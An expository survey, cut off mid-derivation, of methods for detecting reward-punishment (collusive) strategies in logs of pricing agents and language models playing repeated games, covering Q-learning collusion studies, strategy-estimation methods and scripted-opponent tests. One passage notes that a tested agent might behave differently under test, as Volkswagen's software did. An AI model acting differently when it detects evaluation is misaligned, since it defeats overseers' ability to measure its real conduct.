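# Detecting reward-punishment strategies in multi-agent transcripts and behaviour logs

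## Reward-punishment strategies and why outcomes do not reveal them

A party following a reward-punishment strategy in repeated dealings cooperates while the other side cooperates, and responds to a departure in a way that leaves the other side worse off. Two neighbours who lend each other tools, and who would stop lending after a refusal, follow such a strategy. So do firms that keep their prices high because each would start a price war if another undercut. Economists have studied this kind of pricing for decades, since it lets firms overcharge customers without an explicit agreement. Many sellers now use programs that learn from experience to set prices, and in simulated markets such programs, each built only to maximise its own profit, often settle on high prices.

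High prices alone do not show that the programs have learned to punish. To find out whether they have, an investigator usually starts from a behaviour log, which records actions and outcomes, or a transcript, which records what the agents wrote, including messages, notes and reasoning. The theory of repeated games explains why the log tends to lack the events that would answer the question.

### Cooperation in a repeated game

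The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and earn 1 each.

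If agents expect to meet again, defecting now can reduce their payoffs later. The discount factor, δ, measures how much future payoffs count. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. δ can also represent the probability that there is a next round. Hunold and Werner used it this way in *Algorithmic Price Recommendations and Collusion*, an experiment in which human sellers faced a 95% chance of another round after each one.

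Four rules for playing the repeated game come up constantly. Always cooperate does what its name suggests. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a poor one (1 or 0). Each rule amounts to a list of replies to the previous round, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

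| Rule | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only this player defected | Both defected | δ at which defecting against it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | never |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | 0.67 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C | 1 |

The 0.5 for grim trigger comes from comparing two streams of payoffs. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because the best reply to permanent defection is to defect too. That stream is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

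3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the defector's gain in the round it defects, and the denominator is the drop from that round's payoff to the payoff under punishment.

Punishment need not last forever. For a punishment of T rounds, Hunold and Werner derive the condition

δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ (deviation profit − cooperative profit)/(cooperative profit − punishment profit).

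In the dilemma above, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1. One round of punishment is therefore never quite enough, which is why win-stay lose-shift fails to deter defection here, while two rounds are enough once δ reaches about 0.62. In the market that Hunold and Werner built, each of three sellers earns 100 per round by colluding, 270 by undercutting and 10 under punishment. The right-hand side is then 1.89, and at δ = 0.95 it takes three rounds of punishment to make undercutting unprofitable. They also wrote a softer rule, which matches the undercutter's price for one round and then raises it again, and showed that undercutting it is still profitable. A rule can therefore look like punishment without being a deterrent. To count as enforcement, a response to a deviation (a departure from the cooperative behaviour) must go beyond what a non-punishing rival would do and must also make the tested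 deviation unprofitable.

### The standard pricing game

Most research on pricing agents uses a richer game than the dilemma. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made it the common test bed, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies the same demand model to three quite different kinds of agent, language models among them. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every period both set a price at the same moment, knowing past prices. Customers then divide between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing, according to a logit formula, a smooth rule by which the cheaper product gets more of the demand without getting all of it. Firm 1 sells

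q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents the customers' option of not buying. That option matters more than it looks: as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out, without it the most profitable joint price would have no upper limit.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The Nash price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone, is about 1.47 and solves p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q). The monopoly price, which maximises the two firms' joint profit, is about 1.92. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) derives the equation for it, p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2q). The 2 appears because a firm that raises its price alone loses some customers to its rival and others who stop buying, whereas two firms that raise prices together lose only those who stop buying.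 Any price above the Nash price is called supracompetitive, regardless of what keeps it there.

Each firm earns about 0.337 per period at the monopoly price and 0.223 at the Nash price. If its rival charges the monopoly price, a firm can earn the most in a single period by cheating and charging about 1.66, which brings in 0.412. With these profits, the grim-trigger formula gives a minimum discount factor a little under 0.4, consistent with the roughly 40% that Calvano and colleagues report. Their agents use δ = 0.95, so they are patient enough for grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price.

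To compare results across markets, researchers use a collusion index, which places prices or profits on a scale from the Nash level (0) to the monopoly level (1):

index = (average price − Nash price)/(monopoly price − Nash price).

Some papers calculate the index from profits instead of prices, and the two versions can differ considerably. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in this game and found a mean price index of 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. If two firms both charged 1.775, their profit index would be roughly 0.87, because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues use the profit version, so their 70% to 90% is not directly comparable with a price index. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes another defect of the profit version in a four-firm version of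 the game. The index turns negative both when prices fall below the Nash level and when they rise so far above the monopoly level that customers stop buying. Neither version shows why prices are where they are.

The agents in many of these studies learn by Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each price it could set now. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so with 15 possible prices the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from setting that price in that state. In each period the agent usually picks the price with the highest entry in the current row, but sometimes it picks one at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. It then moves the cell it has just used part of the way towards a new estimate, which is the profit it earned plus δ times the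 highest entry in the row for the new state. The procedure contains no concept of a rival or an agreement. After several hundred thousand periods or more, the best price in each row usually stops changing. The table then gives a price for all 225 states, including the many that two settled agents never visit.

Such agents can learn behaviour that looks much like punishment. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes an early set of 1,000 simulations with only two prices, high and low. Always pricing low was the result 18.3% of the time, and in 43% of periods the agents were using a rule with a one-period punishment, identical to win-stay lose-shift. However, with the profits Harrington gives (4 each at the high price, 2 each at the low price, 6 for undercutting), an agent loses exactly as much from one period of punishment as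 it gains from undercutting, so with any discounting, undercutting is slightly profitable. In a game with more prices, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) likewise found a one-period punishment followed by a gradual return, and no grim trigger.

### What economists mean by collusion

Harrington, building on work by George Stigler (1964) and James Friedman (1971), defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a rival for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any firms that charge high prices together. The economic definition requires a causal link between what one firm does now and what the others do later. Firms that got high prices by lobbying the government for a price floor would not be a cartel.

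Friedman's version of the link was grim trigger applied to prices, in which any deviation leads to a permanent return to the Nash price. Dilip Abreu later generalised it to schemes in which failing to carry out a punishment is itself a deviation and restarts the punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso draw two requirements from this tradition. The scheme must respond to departures from a particular path so that they are unprofitable, and carrying out the threat must be in the punisher's own interest given the scheme.

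Courts have mostly avoided this definition. Harrington explains that in the United States, collusion in the economic sense is lawful, but communicating to reach it is illegal. Judges settled on communication because a pricing strategy is in managers' heads, where no one can inspect it. With an algorithm, however, "the firm's strategy is, in principle, observable". Harrington therefore proposes to prohibit pricing algorithms that have certain properties. Testers could check for those properties statically, by examining the program without running it, or dynamically, by feeding it chosen inputs, such as a rival's price cut, and recording the prices it outputs.

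Harrington outlines a research programme for deciding which properties to prohibit. Researchers would create simulated markets in which learning algorithms sometimes collude and sometimes compete, look for properties that appear only in the collusive cases, and then rerun the markets with those properties barred to see whether prices fall. A property is useful if it appears far more often among collusive algorithms than among competitive ones. The legal premise is now disputed, as *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that existing antitrust law can already reach tacit collusion by algorithms. A test of conduct is needed whether or not that argument is right.

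The definition also covers cases where reward and punishment help customers. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) gives the example of a buyer who deals repeatedly with a group of sellers and gets better quality because of reward and punishment. Detecting a reward-punishment strategy therefore identifies a mechanism, but establishing whether that mechanism does harm needs a separate argument.

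### Why successful punishment leaves no trace

Game theorists call a situation on path if it arises in actual play, and off path if it would arise only after someone deviated. Two cooperating players who make no mistakes stay in the first column of the table of strategies above, where every rule has the same entry. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) gives an example in which one player uses tit-for-tat, the other uses grim trigger, and both cooperate in every round. The log would be identical if either or both were replaced with a player that always cooperates, because the three rules differ only in how they respond to defection, which never occurs. Since all these pairings would produce the same log with certainty, no statistical method can use it to tell the rules apart, even if the log were ten times as long.

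Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020, in *Science*) note that in human cartels the retaliatory price cut may never happen, because the expectation of it deters firms from deviating. The more effective the threat, the less retaliation there is to observe. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) reports a similar pattern in learning agents. Two agents each had to sell a block of the same asset by a deadline, and selling fast depressed the price for both. During training, deviations and the aggressive selling that followed them became more common and later declined, so the late part of the training log would show little of either. Yet the finished agents still retaliated effectively when the experimenters imposed a deviation.

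Real logs are rarely so clean. Agents explore, make errors or face newcomers, and each such event can show how the others respond to a disruption. Some ambiguity remains, because a visible price war can also have innocent explanations. The *Science* article mentions falling costs and falling demand. Firms that cannot see each other's prices may also fight price wars when no one has cheated.

### Other roads to the same outcome

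Fixed habit is the simplest explanation for high prices that doesn't involve punishment. An agent may charge a high price because it always has, and have no response prepared for a rival that undercuts it. Two agents that learned together may also develop a joint habit, each adapting so closely to the other's quirks that both return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the standard pricing experiments produce this kind of habit. An agent with a punishing rule should still apply it with a new partner, whereas a joint habit would not carry over.

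Ordinary competition produces reactions that resemble retaliation. In the standard pricing game, if a rival drops from the monopoly price to the Nash price, the price that maximises a firm's current profit falls from about 1.66 to about 1.47. A firm would make that cut even if it had no intention of punishing its rival. The size of that cut is the best-response baseline, and only the part of a price cut that goes beyond it is evidence of punishment. Chassang and Ortner likewise define competitive behaviour as the best reply in the current period to what the other firms are doing. Even very high prices can fit this definition. For example, when customers must spend time or money to find out each shop's price, all the shops may charge the monopoly price and none could gain by changing its own, a result known as the Diamond paradox.

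Prices can also move together because of a shared cause. Harrington's example is petrol stations that all buy at the same wholesale price. When the price of crude oil rises, they raise their prices by similar amounts at about the same time, and the log looks as if one firm invited the others to raise prices and they accepted. An investigator who has no data on costs and demand cannot tell the two explanations apart.

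Agents can also produce outcomes that look collusive because their learning has failed. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which Q-learning agents chose how much to produce. The agents held output down and so kept prices up, which looked like collusion. But agents with no memory and no concern for the future held output down even more, although they had no way to punish and no reason to fear punishment. Calvano and colleagues' own pricing agents show a slight version of this effect. As the discount factor δ was lowered to 0.35, the profit index fell from over 80% to 16%, as the theory of deterrence predicts. Below 0.35 the index rose again slightly, and punishment cannot explain that rise. However, in about half the sessions at their main setting, both agents played exact best replies to each other on path, and the average loss from imperfect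 play was only 0.2%, which is inconsistent with gross incompetence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept these figures and still reject the punishment interpretation, so near-optimal play on path does not settle what the agents would do off it.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes pricing agents that could see only their own last price, never the rival's, and still reached supracompetitive prices. After one agent deviated, the rival priced as before because it could not see the deviation, and the deviator's own later prices reduced its profits. Courthoud counts this as a reward-punishment scheme. It seems closer to failed learning, because no agent lowers another's profits in response to what the other did, and the deviator could avoid the loss by choosing better prices. The case also shows that an algorithm can't be declared safe just because rivals' prices are not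 among its inputs.

The last possibility is a deterred agent, which cooperates because it has learned that deviating brings punishment but has no tendency to punish anyone itself. Always cooperating is a good reply to grim trigger when δ is at least 0.5, so one player can be grim and the other merely deterred. The grim player's own cooperation then needs another explanation, such as habit, because the deterred player would not punish it for defecting. The difference matters for interventions, because removing the punishing rule from the grim player could free the deterred player to compete, while retraining the deterred player not to punish would change nothing.

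### What an investigator may have to work with

An analyst with only a behaviour log can measure how far prices are above the Nash level, if costs and demand are known, and can determine whether each firm was giving up immediate profit. If the log contains deviations, the analyst can also measure what followed them. The log does not show what would have followed a deviation that never happened.

A transcript may also include an agent's stated reasons. An agent built on a language model may write that it is holding its price because it fears a price war, or that it plans to match any price cut. The first statement is direct evidence about whether the agent is deterred, and the second is evidence about whether it would deter others. However, an agent may not act as it says it will, and it may follow a punishing rule without ever writing about it.

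An investigator who can run an agent again can learn much more, because they can create the missing off-path situations. They can override one agent's price and watch how the other responds, or swap in a partner that never retaliates and see whether the agent begins to undercut. Results can differ between markets. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that a forced deviation drew punishment in two of three selected scenarios, with a lopsided response in one of the two, and no clear punishment in the third. Harrington foresaw two practical limits. There are far more possible inputs than anyone can try, and an agent that is still learning may no longer follow the rule it had when the suspicious prices appeared. The usual remedy for the second is to test a frozen policy, which is a trained agent with learning and exploration switched off, ideally saved when those prices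 appeared. Chassang and Ortner add that an agent might behave differently when tested, citing Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software kept emissions low under test conditions but not in normal use.

Access to a model's internals is the deepest form of access, but its usefulness depends on the model. A Q-learning agent's table specifies its strategy, so researchers can read off its response to every possible price cut without running it. Harrington expected that inspecting a neural network's code would be of little use, because the path from numbers to decisions is too complex to follow. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the model or its situation from the model's internal activations. A successful probe would show that the model contains information about, say, a coming punishment, but researchers would need a further experiment on the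 running model to establish whether that information influences the price.

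## Matching choice logs to known strategies

If a log contains at least a few defections, an analyst can compare an agent's moves with those that tit-for-tat, grim trigger and other known rules would have produced in the same situations. Experimental economists have a standard procedure for this, the strategy frequency estimation method, which uses the recorded moves of a group of players to estimate the share of the group that follows each rule.

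### How the estimate works

The analyst begins with a list of candidate strategies. For every round of a player's log, the analyst works out which move each candidate would have made after that history, and counts how often the player's actual move agrees. Players sometimes slip, so the method includes an error rate, γ. A player who follows a rule makes the prescribed move with probability 1 − γ and the other move with probability γ. If strategy k agrees with player i's move in m rounds and disagrees in n rounds, the likelihood of the log under that strategy is

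Pᵢ(k) = (1 − γ)ᵐ × γⁿ.

Suppose the opponent plays C C D C C, the agent plays C C C D C, and the error rate is 10%. The table gives the result for six candidate strategies. One of them, two-round punishment, answers a defection with two rounds of defection and then cooperates again.

| Candidate | Prescribed moves | Rounds that agree | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C | 5 | 0.59 |
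| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 4 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D | 4 | 0.066 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C C C D D | 4 | 0.066 |
| Two-round punishment | C C C D D | 4 | 0.066 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 1 | 0.00009 |

After three rounds, the five cooperative rules are still tied at a likelihood of 0.9³, or 0.73, because the agent has not yet had a chance to respond to the opponent's defection. The agent's defection in round 4 lowers the likelihood of always cooperate to 0.073 and leaves the four punishing rules tied at 0.66. Tit-for-tat has the highest likelihood only after round 5, when the agent goes back to cooperating. Retaliation therefore shows that an agent probably isn't an unconditional cooperator, but the analyst needs to see the agent's later moves to tell which punishing rule it follows.

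The analyst doesn't know which rule each player follows, so the method treats every player as a random draw from a population in which a share πₖ follows strategy k. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, write the quantity to maximise as

Σᵢ ln(Σₖ πₖ Pᵢ(k)),

where the shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The inner sum is the probability of one player's log, averaged over the rules that the player might be following. A computer searches for the shares and the error rate that make the whole set of logs most probable.

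Suppose ten agents each meet the opponent above. Six reply C C C D C, and four cooperate throughout. If tit-for-tat and always cooperate are the only candidates and the error rate is fixed at 10%, the best estimate of the share using tit-for-tat is 62.5%. This is higher than the observed 60% because random errors push the observed split towards half and half, and the estimate corrects for that. If we also estimate the error rate, the best estimate is zero, since the two rules explain every move, and the tit-for-tat share becomes exactly 60%.

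These shares describe a population. To classify a single agent, the analyst combines its likelihoods with a prior estimate of how common each rule is. If all six rules are equally common, the log in the table gives tit-for-tat a probability of 69%, and a second identical log would raise that to 95%.

### Checking the method on people

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, developed the method for an experiment with 266 students. A finite log cannot single out one of infinitely many possible strategies, so they restricted the choice to the six rules in the table. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a 50% or 75% chance of another round and one of three payoffs for mutual cooperation. The method assumes that a player keeps the same rule from one game to the next, so they used only games that started after 110 rounds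 of play, by which time behaviour had probably settled. The same assumption is a reason to use a frozen policy when the player is a learning agent.

The estimated share of always defect was 92% where the payoffs ruled out cooperation as an equilibrium. Under the conditions most favourable to cooperation, it was zero, and the share of tit-for-tat was 56%. Together, the two strategies accounted for 80% of the data, while the share of grim trigger was not statistically significant under any of the six conditions. But the estimates were much less precise where people cooperated more. The standard error on grim trigger's share was at most 4 percentage points in the four least cooperative conditions and about 20 points in the two most cooperative. In one of those two, grim trigger's estimated share was 27%, but the true share could easily be zero.

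Another way to learn people's strategies is to ask for them. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, had participants design a strategy to play in their place. In one version, which they label "memory 1 elicitation", a strategy could depend only on the previous round. Broadly the same rules were common in the elicited strategies and in the estimates. Elicitation covers histories that never arise in play, which is information that a cooperative log lacks. But the questions can suggest behaviour that participants would not have thought of, and participants can only give rules that fit the form.

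### Too few defections

The application by Anwar and Georgalos shows how much the method depends on defections. Between March and June 2026, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against one another. Everyone played seven games, with an 80% chance of another round after each round. Some could chat with the model before each game, some before every round, and some not at all. Chat raised people's cooperation with the model from 49% to about 85%, and it made little difference whether they could chat once per game or every round.

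The table below gives the main estimates and the share of rounds that came after a defection in the same game. Only those rounds can distinguish the cooperative rules from one another.

| Condition | Rounds after a defection | People: always defect | People: always cooperate | People: tit-for-tat | People: grim trigger | GPT-5.2: tit-for-tat | GPT-5.2: grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
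| Model, no chat | 46.5% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% | 90% | 8% |
| Model, chat before each game | 15.8% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% | 47% | 43% |
| Model, chat every round | 16.1% | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 64% | 0% |
| Human, chat every round | 28.5% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% | – | – |

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who can talk every round tend to reciprocate with a human partner and to cooperate unconditionally with the model. The drop in tit-for-tat is large and statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the evidence for the rise in unconditional cooperation is weaker (p = 0.06). Each person played 30 rounds, which left only about five informative rounds per person with chat and the model as partner. Anwar and Georgalos caution that the shares describe play that is consistent with a strategy, and do not establish what someone would do in situations that did not arise during play.

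These estimates can be misleading. GPT-5.2's estimated share of grim trigger jumps from 8% to 43% and then falls to zero, although the model was the same throughout and opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of its games under every condition. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the jump to the different histories the model encountered.

They also report that, without chat, the model answered a human defection with 2.4 rounds of defection on average, which they regard as unforgiving. That reading is open to doubt because tit-for-tat also keeps defecting for as long as the other side does, and they estimate that 40% of the people in this condition always defected. The length of a punishment is evidence of a grudge only if the other side has gone back to cooperating.

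Reading the logs by eye is no safer than the likelihood calculation, which at least shows when several strategies fit equally well. In the experiment in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people studied records of play and built rules to fit them. When several strategies fitted equally well, participants tended to infer a punishment strategy. Someone searching for collusion probably has at least as strong a tendency to do so.

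Planned noise can supply the missing defections. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had people play a version of the game that sometimes changed their intended moves, so even two committed cooperators experienced defections. Anwar and Georgalos describe an earlier experiment, by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which each action came through correctly with probability 0.9. At that rate, two people who intend to cooperate throughout a five-round game have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of at least one accidental defection in the first four rounds, early enough for the log to include a reply. The experimenter also knows which defections were accidents, so the analysis can still use the players' intended moves.

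However, adding noise to reveal players' strategies can also change those strategies. Fudenberg and his co-authors found that the successful strategies in the cooperative conditions were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Leniency makes sense when many defections are accidents, but the same players might be quicker to punish if every defection were deliberate.

### Strategies missing from the list

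The method can only find strategies on the candidate list, so it can also misclassify lenient players. A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row responds to a single defection exactly as an unconditional cooperator would. If the list has no lenient rule, the method will count this player under always cooperate, and the output will show no sign of the mistake. Other omissions are easier to notice because a poor fit raises the error rate, even though the estimated shares still add up to 1. An error rate near 50% would mean that the candidates predict no better than a coin toss. In Anwar and Georgalos's data, the rate was 16.5% for people without chat and 2% to 3% for GPT-5.2, so the six rules described the model's moves much more closely than those people's.

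Listing more candidate strategies does not fully solve the problem. Dvorak and Fehrler estimated the shares of 24 strategies, but Anwar and Georgalos used only six because their games were short and many similar strategies would have fit the same few rounds.

A list of candidate strategies drawn up for people may suit machines badly. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 estimates gave win-stay lose-shift a share of at most 2%, but the most successful Q-learning agents in Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) learned that rule. Werner read it directly from the agents' tables, which were small because his market had only six possible prices. Anwar and Georgalos summarise a study by Kasberger and colleagues that applied the estimation method to Q-learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma. When the same agents stayed together, they seldom used grim trigger. They sustained cooperation with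 win-stay lose-shift and with win-shift lose-shift, a cycling rule that people hardly ever use. If an analyst had left win-shift lose-shift off the list, its share would have been assigned to something else.

The same problem affects classifiers, which learn to recognise strategies from labelled examples. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, generated artificial logs of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. In some of the logs, 5% of the moves were random errors. They trained several kinds of classifier on these logs and applied the best one to ten-round games played in English or Vietnamese by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, with 40 games per setting. The recognised strategies varied with the model and the language, and at times the language mattered as much as the model.

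Huynh and colleagues set aside the logs that the classifier labelled with low confidence, since these might contain behaviour outside the four categories. But grim trigger, which is not one of their labels, prescribes the same moves as win-stay lose-shift when an opponent defects once and then cooperates, as the first table in this section shows. The classifier could therefore label a grim-trigger agent's log as win-stay lose-shift with high confidence, and the log would not be set aside. For rules this simple, a classifier can at best approximate the likelihood calculation. It is more useful when a strategy is easy to simulate but hard to write as a formula.

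### Scripted opponents

If the agent can still be run, the experimenter can test it against a scripted opponent that defects in chosen rounds, instead of waiting for a useful history to occur. One defection followed by steady cooperation distinguishes tit-for-tat, two-round punishment and grim trigger, provided the game lasts long enough. Two defections in a row distinguish grim trigger from win-stay lose-shift, which returns to cooperation after a round in which both sides defected. They also reveal a lenient agent that did not punish the first defection.

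Longer punishments take longer games to identify. If the opponent defects in round 1, an agent that punishes for two rounds returns to cooperation in round 4, the first round where its log differs from grim trigger's. An agent that punishes for ten rounds would return in round 12, so a ten-round game is too short to distinguish it from grim trigger.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments in which language models played against ten scripted strategies and one another, making nearly 32,000 decisions. Depending on the tournament, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so its chance of reaching a fourth round was 73%, 42% or less than 2%. In the tournament with the 75% chance, three-quarters of the matches ended after one round and so recorded no response to an opponent's earlier move.

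Varying the ending probability also helps test for deterrence, because a deterred agent has less reason to cooperate when punishment is less likely to arrive. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that their models behaved differently as the expected length of the game changed. Older models may not have done so. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Kasberger and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates almost regardless of the chance of another round, which suggests a habit of cooperating more than a fear of retaliation.

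Prober, one of the scripts in these tournaments, tests whether its opponent retaliates. It cooperates, defects and cooperates again, and if the other player retaliates, it defects for the rest of the match. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect against it from round 3 onwards, except that tit-for-tat cooperates in round 4. Only that round can distinguish them, so a script that kept cooperating after its test defection would reveal more. Another script, Bayesian, runs the likelihood calculation during play. It keeps a probability for each of four possible opponent strategies and, like any such calculation, can't recognise a strategy outside its set. It updates the probabilities after every move and plays the best reply to the most likely strategy.

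The models had recognisable styles. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, OpenAI's models cooperated even when doing so put them at a serious disadvantage, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most willing to restore cooperation. An agent that cooperates only to avoid retaliation would be expected to exploit a partner that never retaliates, so scripted opponents that always cooperate belong in any such test battery, alongside those that defect.

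Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, with 13 scripted opponents for the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave that number. For each model, Affonso calculated how often it cooperated after the opponent had cooperated and after the opponent had defected, pooling the rounds from all the cooperation games:

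| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

These figures clearly separate models that respond to the opponent from one that defects regardless. They are much weaker evidence for the distinction between reciprocators, which Affonso compares to tit-for-tat, and grudge-holders, which he compares to grim trigger. Both rules defect straight after a defection, so both would produce a rate near zero in the third column. The labels do not follow that column consistently either, since GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro. The two rules differ when an opponent has defected earlier but has since returned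 to cooperation, and the pooled rates mix those rounds with rounds of unbroken cooperation. The most capable models also played each scripted opponent only once per game.

In fixed-length games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of the rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, when no punishment could follow. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. A deterred agent would change its behaviour as Gemini did, but Gemini could also have learned from textbooks to defect in the last round. None of the six standard rules changes its behaviour in the final round, so the estimation method would record these defections as errors.

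The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that a prompt praising defection would heavily bias the data. Its own prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which might lead a model to recite well-known advice such as tit-for-tat. Affonso replaced the move names with arbitrary letters. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a setup with five scripted opponents in which the prompt reveals neither the name of the game nor the opponent's rule, so the model has to infer which opponent it faces from the moves. A strategy label also applies only to the model version tested. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models.

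Matching moves to strategies is harder when the moves are prices. An agent that maximizes only current profit defects in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, but in the standard pricing game it responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price to the best-response baseline. If an analyst codes every low price as a defection, this ordinary competitor will look like a tit-for-tat player.

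## Measuring how strongly an agent reacts to its rival

An analyst can measure how much an agent's next move depends on what its rival has just done, instead of choosing the agent's strategy from a list. In the prisoner's dilemma, the result is a set of probabilities for the agent's next move, given the rival's last one. In a pricing game, it is how many cents the agent follows its rival up or down for each cent the rival changes its price.

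### Four probabilities from a log

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round, which has four possible outcomes. An opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, therefore describe the strategy completely. The probabilities are usually written (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD), where the first letter is the agent's own last move and the second is its rival's. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0). An agent that tosses a coin every round is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

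The analyst estimates each probability by finding the rounds with that outcome and counting how often the agent cooperated in the next round. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a program called Extort-2 plays 20 rounds against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting. They report only the counts, and the table adds exact binomial intervals.

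| Previous round | Times it occurred | Agent then cooperated | Estimate | 95% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 100% | 16–100% | 89% |
| Only the rival defected | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1–72% | 50% |
| Only the agent defected | 8 | 3 | 38% | 9–76% | 33% |
| Both defected | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0–60% | 0% |

All four intervals include 50%, so we can't rule out, for any of these rows, that the agent is choosing by coin toss. It takes about 96 observations to measure a probability near one half to within 10 percentage points. If the relevant outcome occurs in one round out of 20, collecting that many observations takes about 1,900 rounds.

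A natural measure of retaliation is p_CC − p_CD, the drop in cooperation when the rival defects on a cooperating agent. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an unconditional cooperator. For Extort-2, the true value is 0.39, but the estimate from the 20-round log is 0.80.

Some outcomes may never occur. Knight and colleagues fill these gaps with the agent's overall cooperation rate, which is convenient but can hide a reward-punishment strategy. If two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, the method records each as (1, 1, 1, 1), an unconditional cooperator. Leaving the gaps empty is safer, as is adding noise to the game, which Knight and colleagues also suggest.

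The estimates also depend on the opponent if the agent remembers more than one round. An agent that retaliates only after two defections in a row will seem harsher against a rival that defects in long runs than against one that defects now and then.

### Using a threat to take a larger share

The strategies discussed so far use the threat of defection to keep both sides cooperating on equal terms. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that the same threat can secure an unequal split. They found a family of memory-one strategies, called zero-determinant strategies, that force a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs.

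To build one, the agent picks three numbers α, β and γ and sets

p_CC = 1 + 3α + 3β + γ
p_CD = 1 + 0α + 5β + γ
p_DC = 5α + 0β + γ
p_DD = α + β + γ.

In each line, α multiplies the agent's own payoff from that outcome and β multiplies the rival's. If all four results are valid probabilities, then in the long run

α × (agent's average payoff) + β × (rival's average payoff) + γ = 0,

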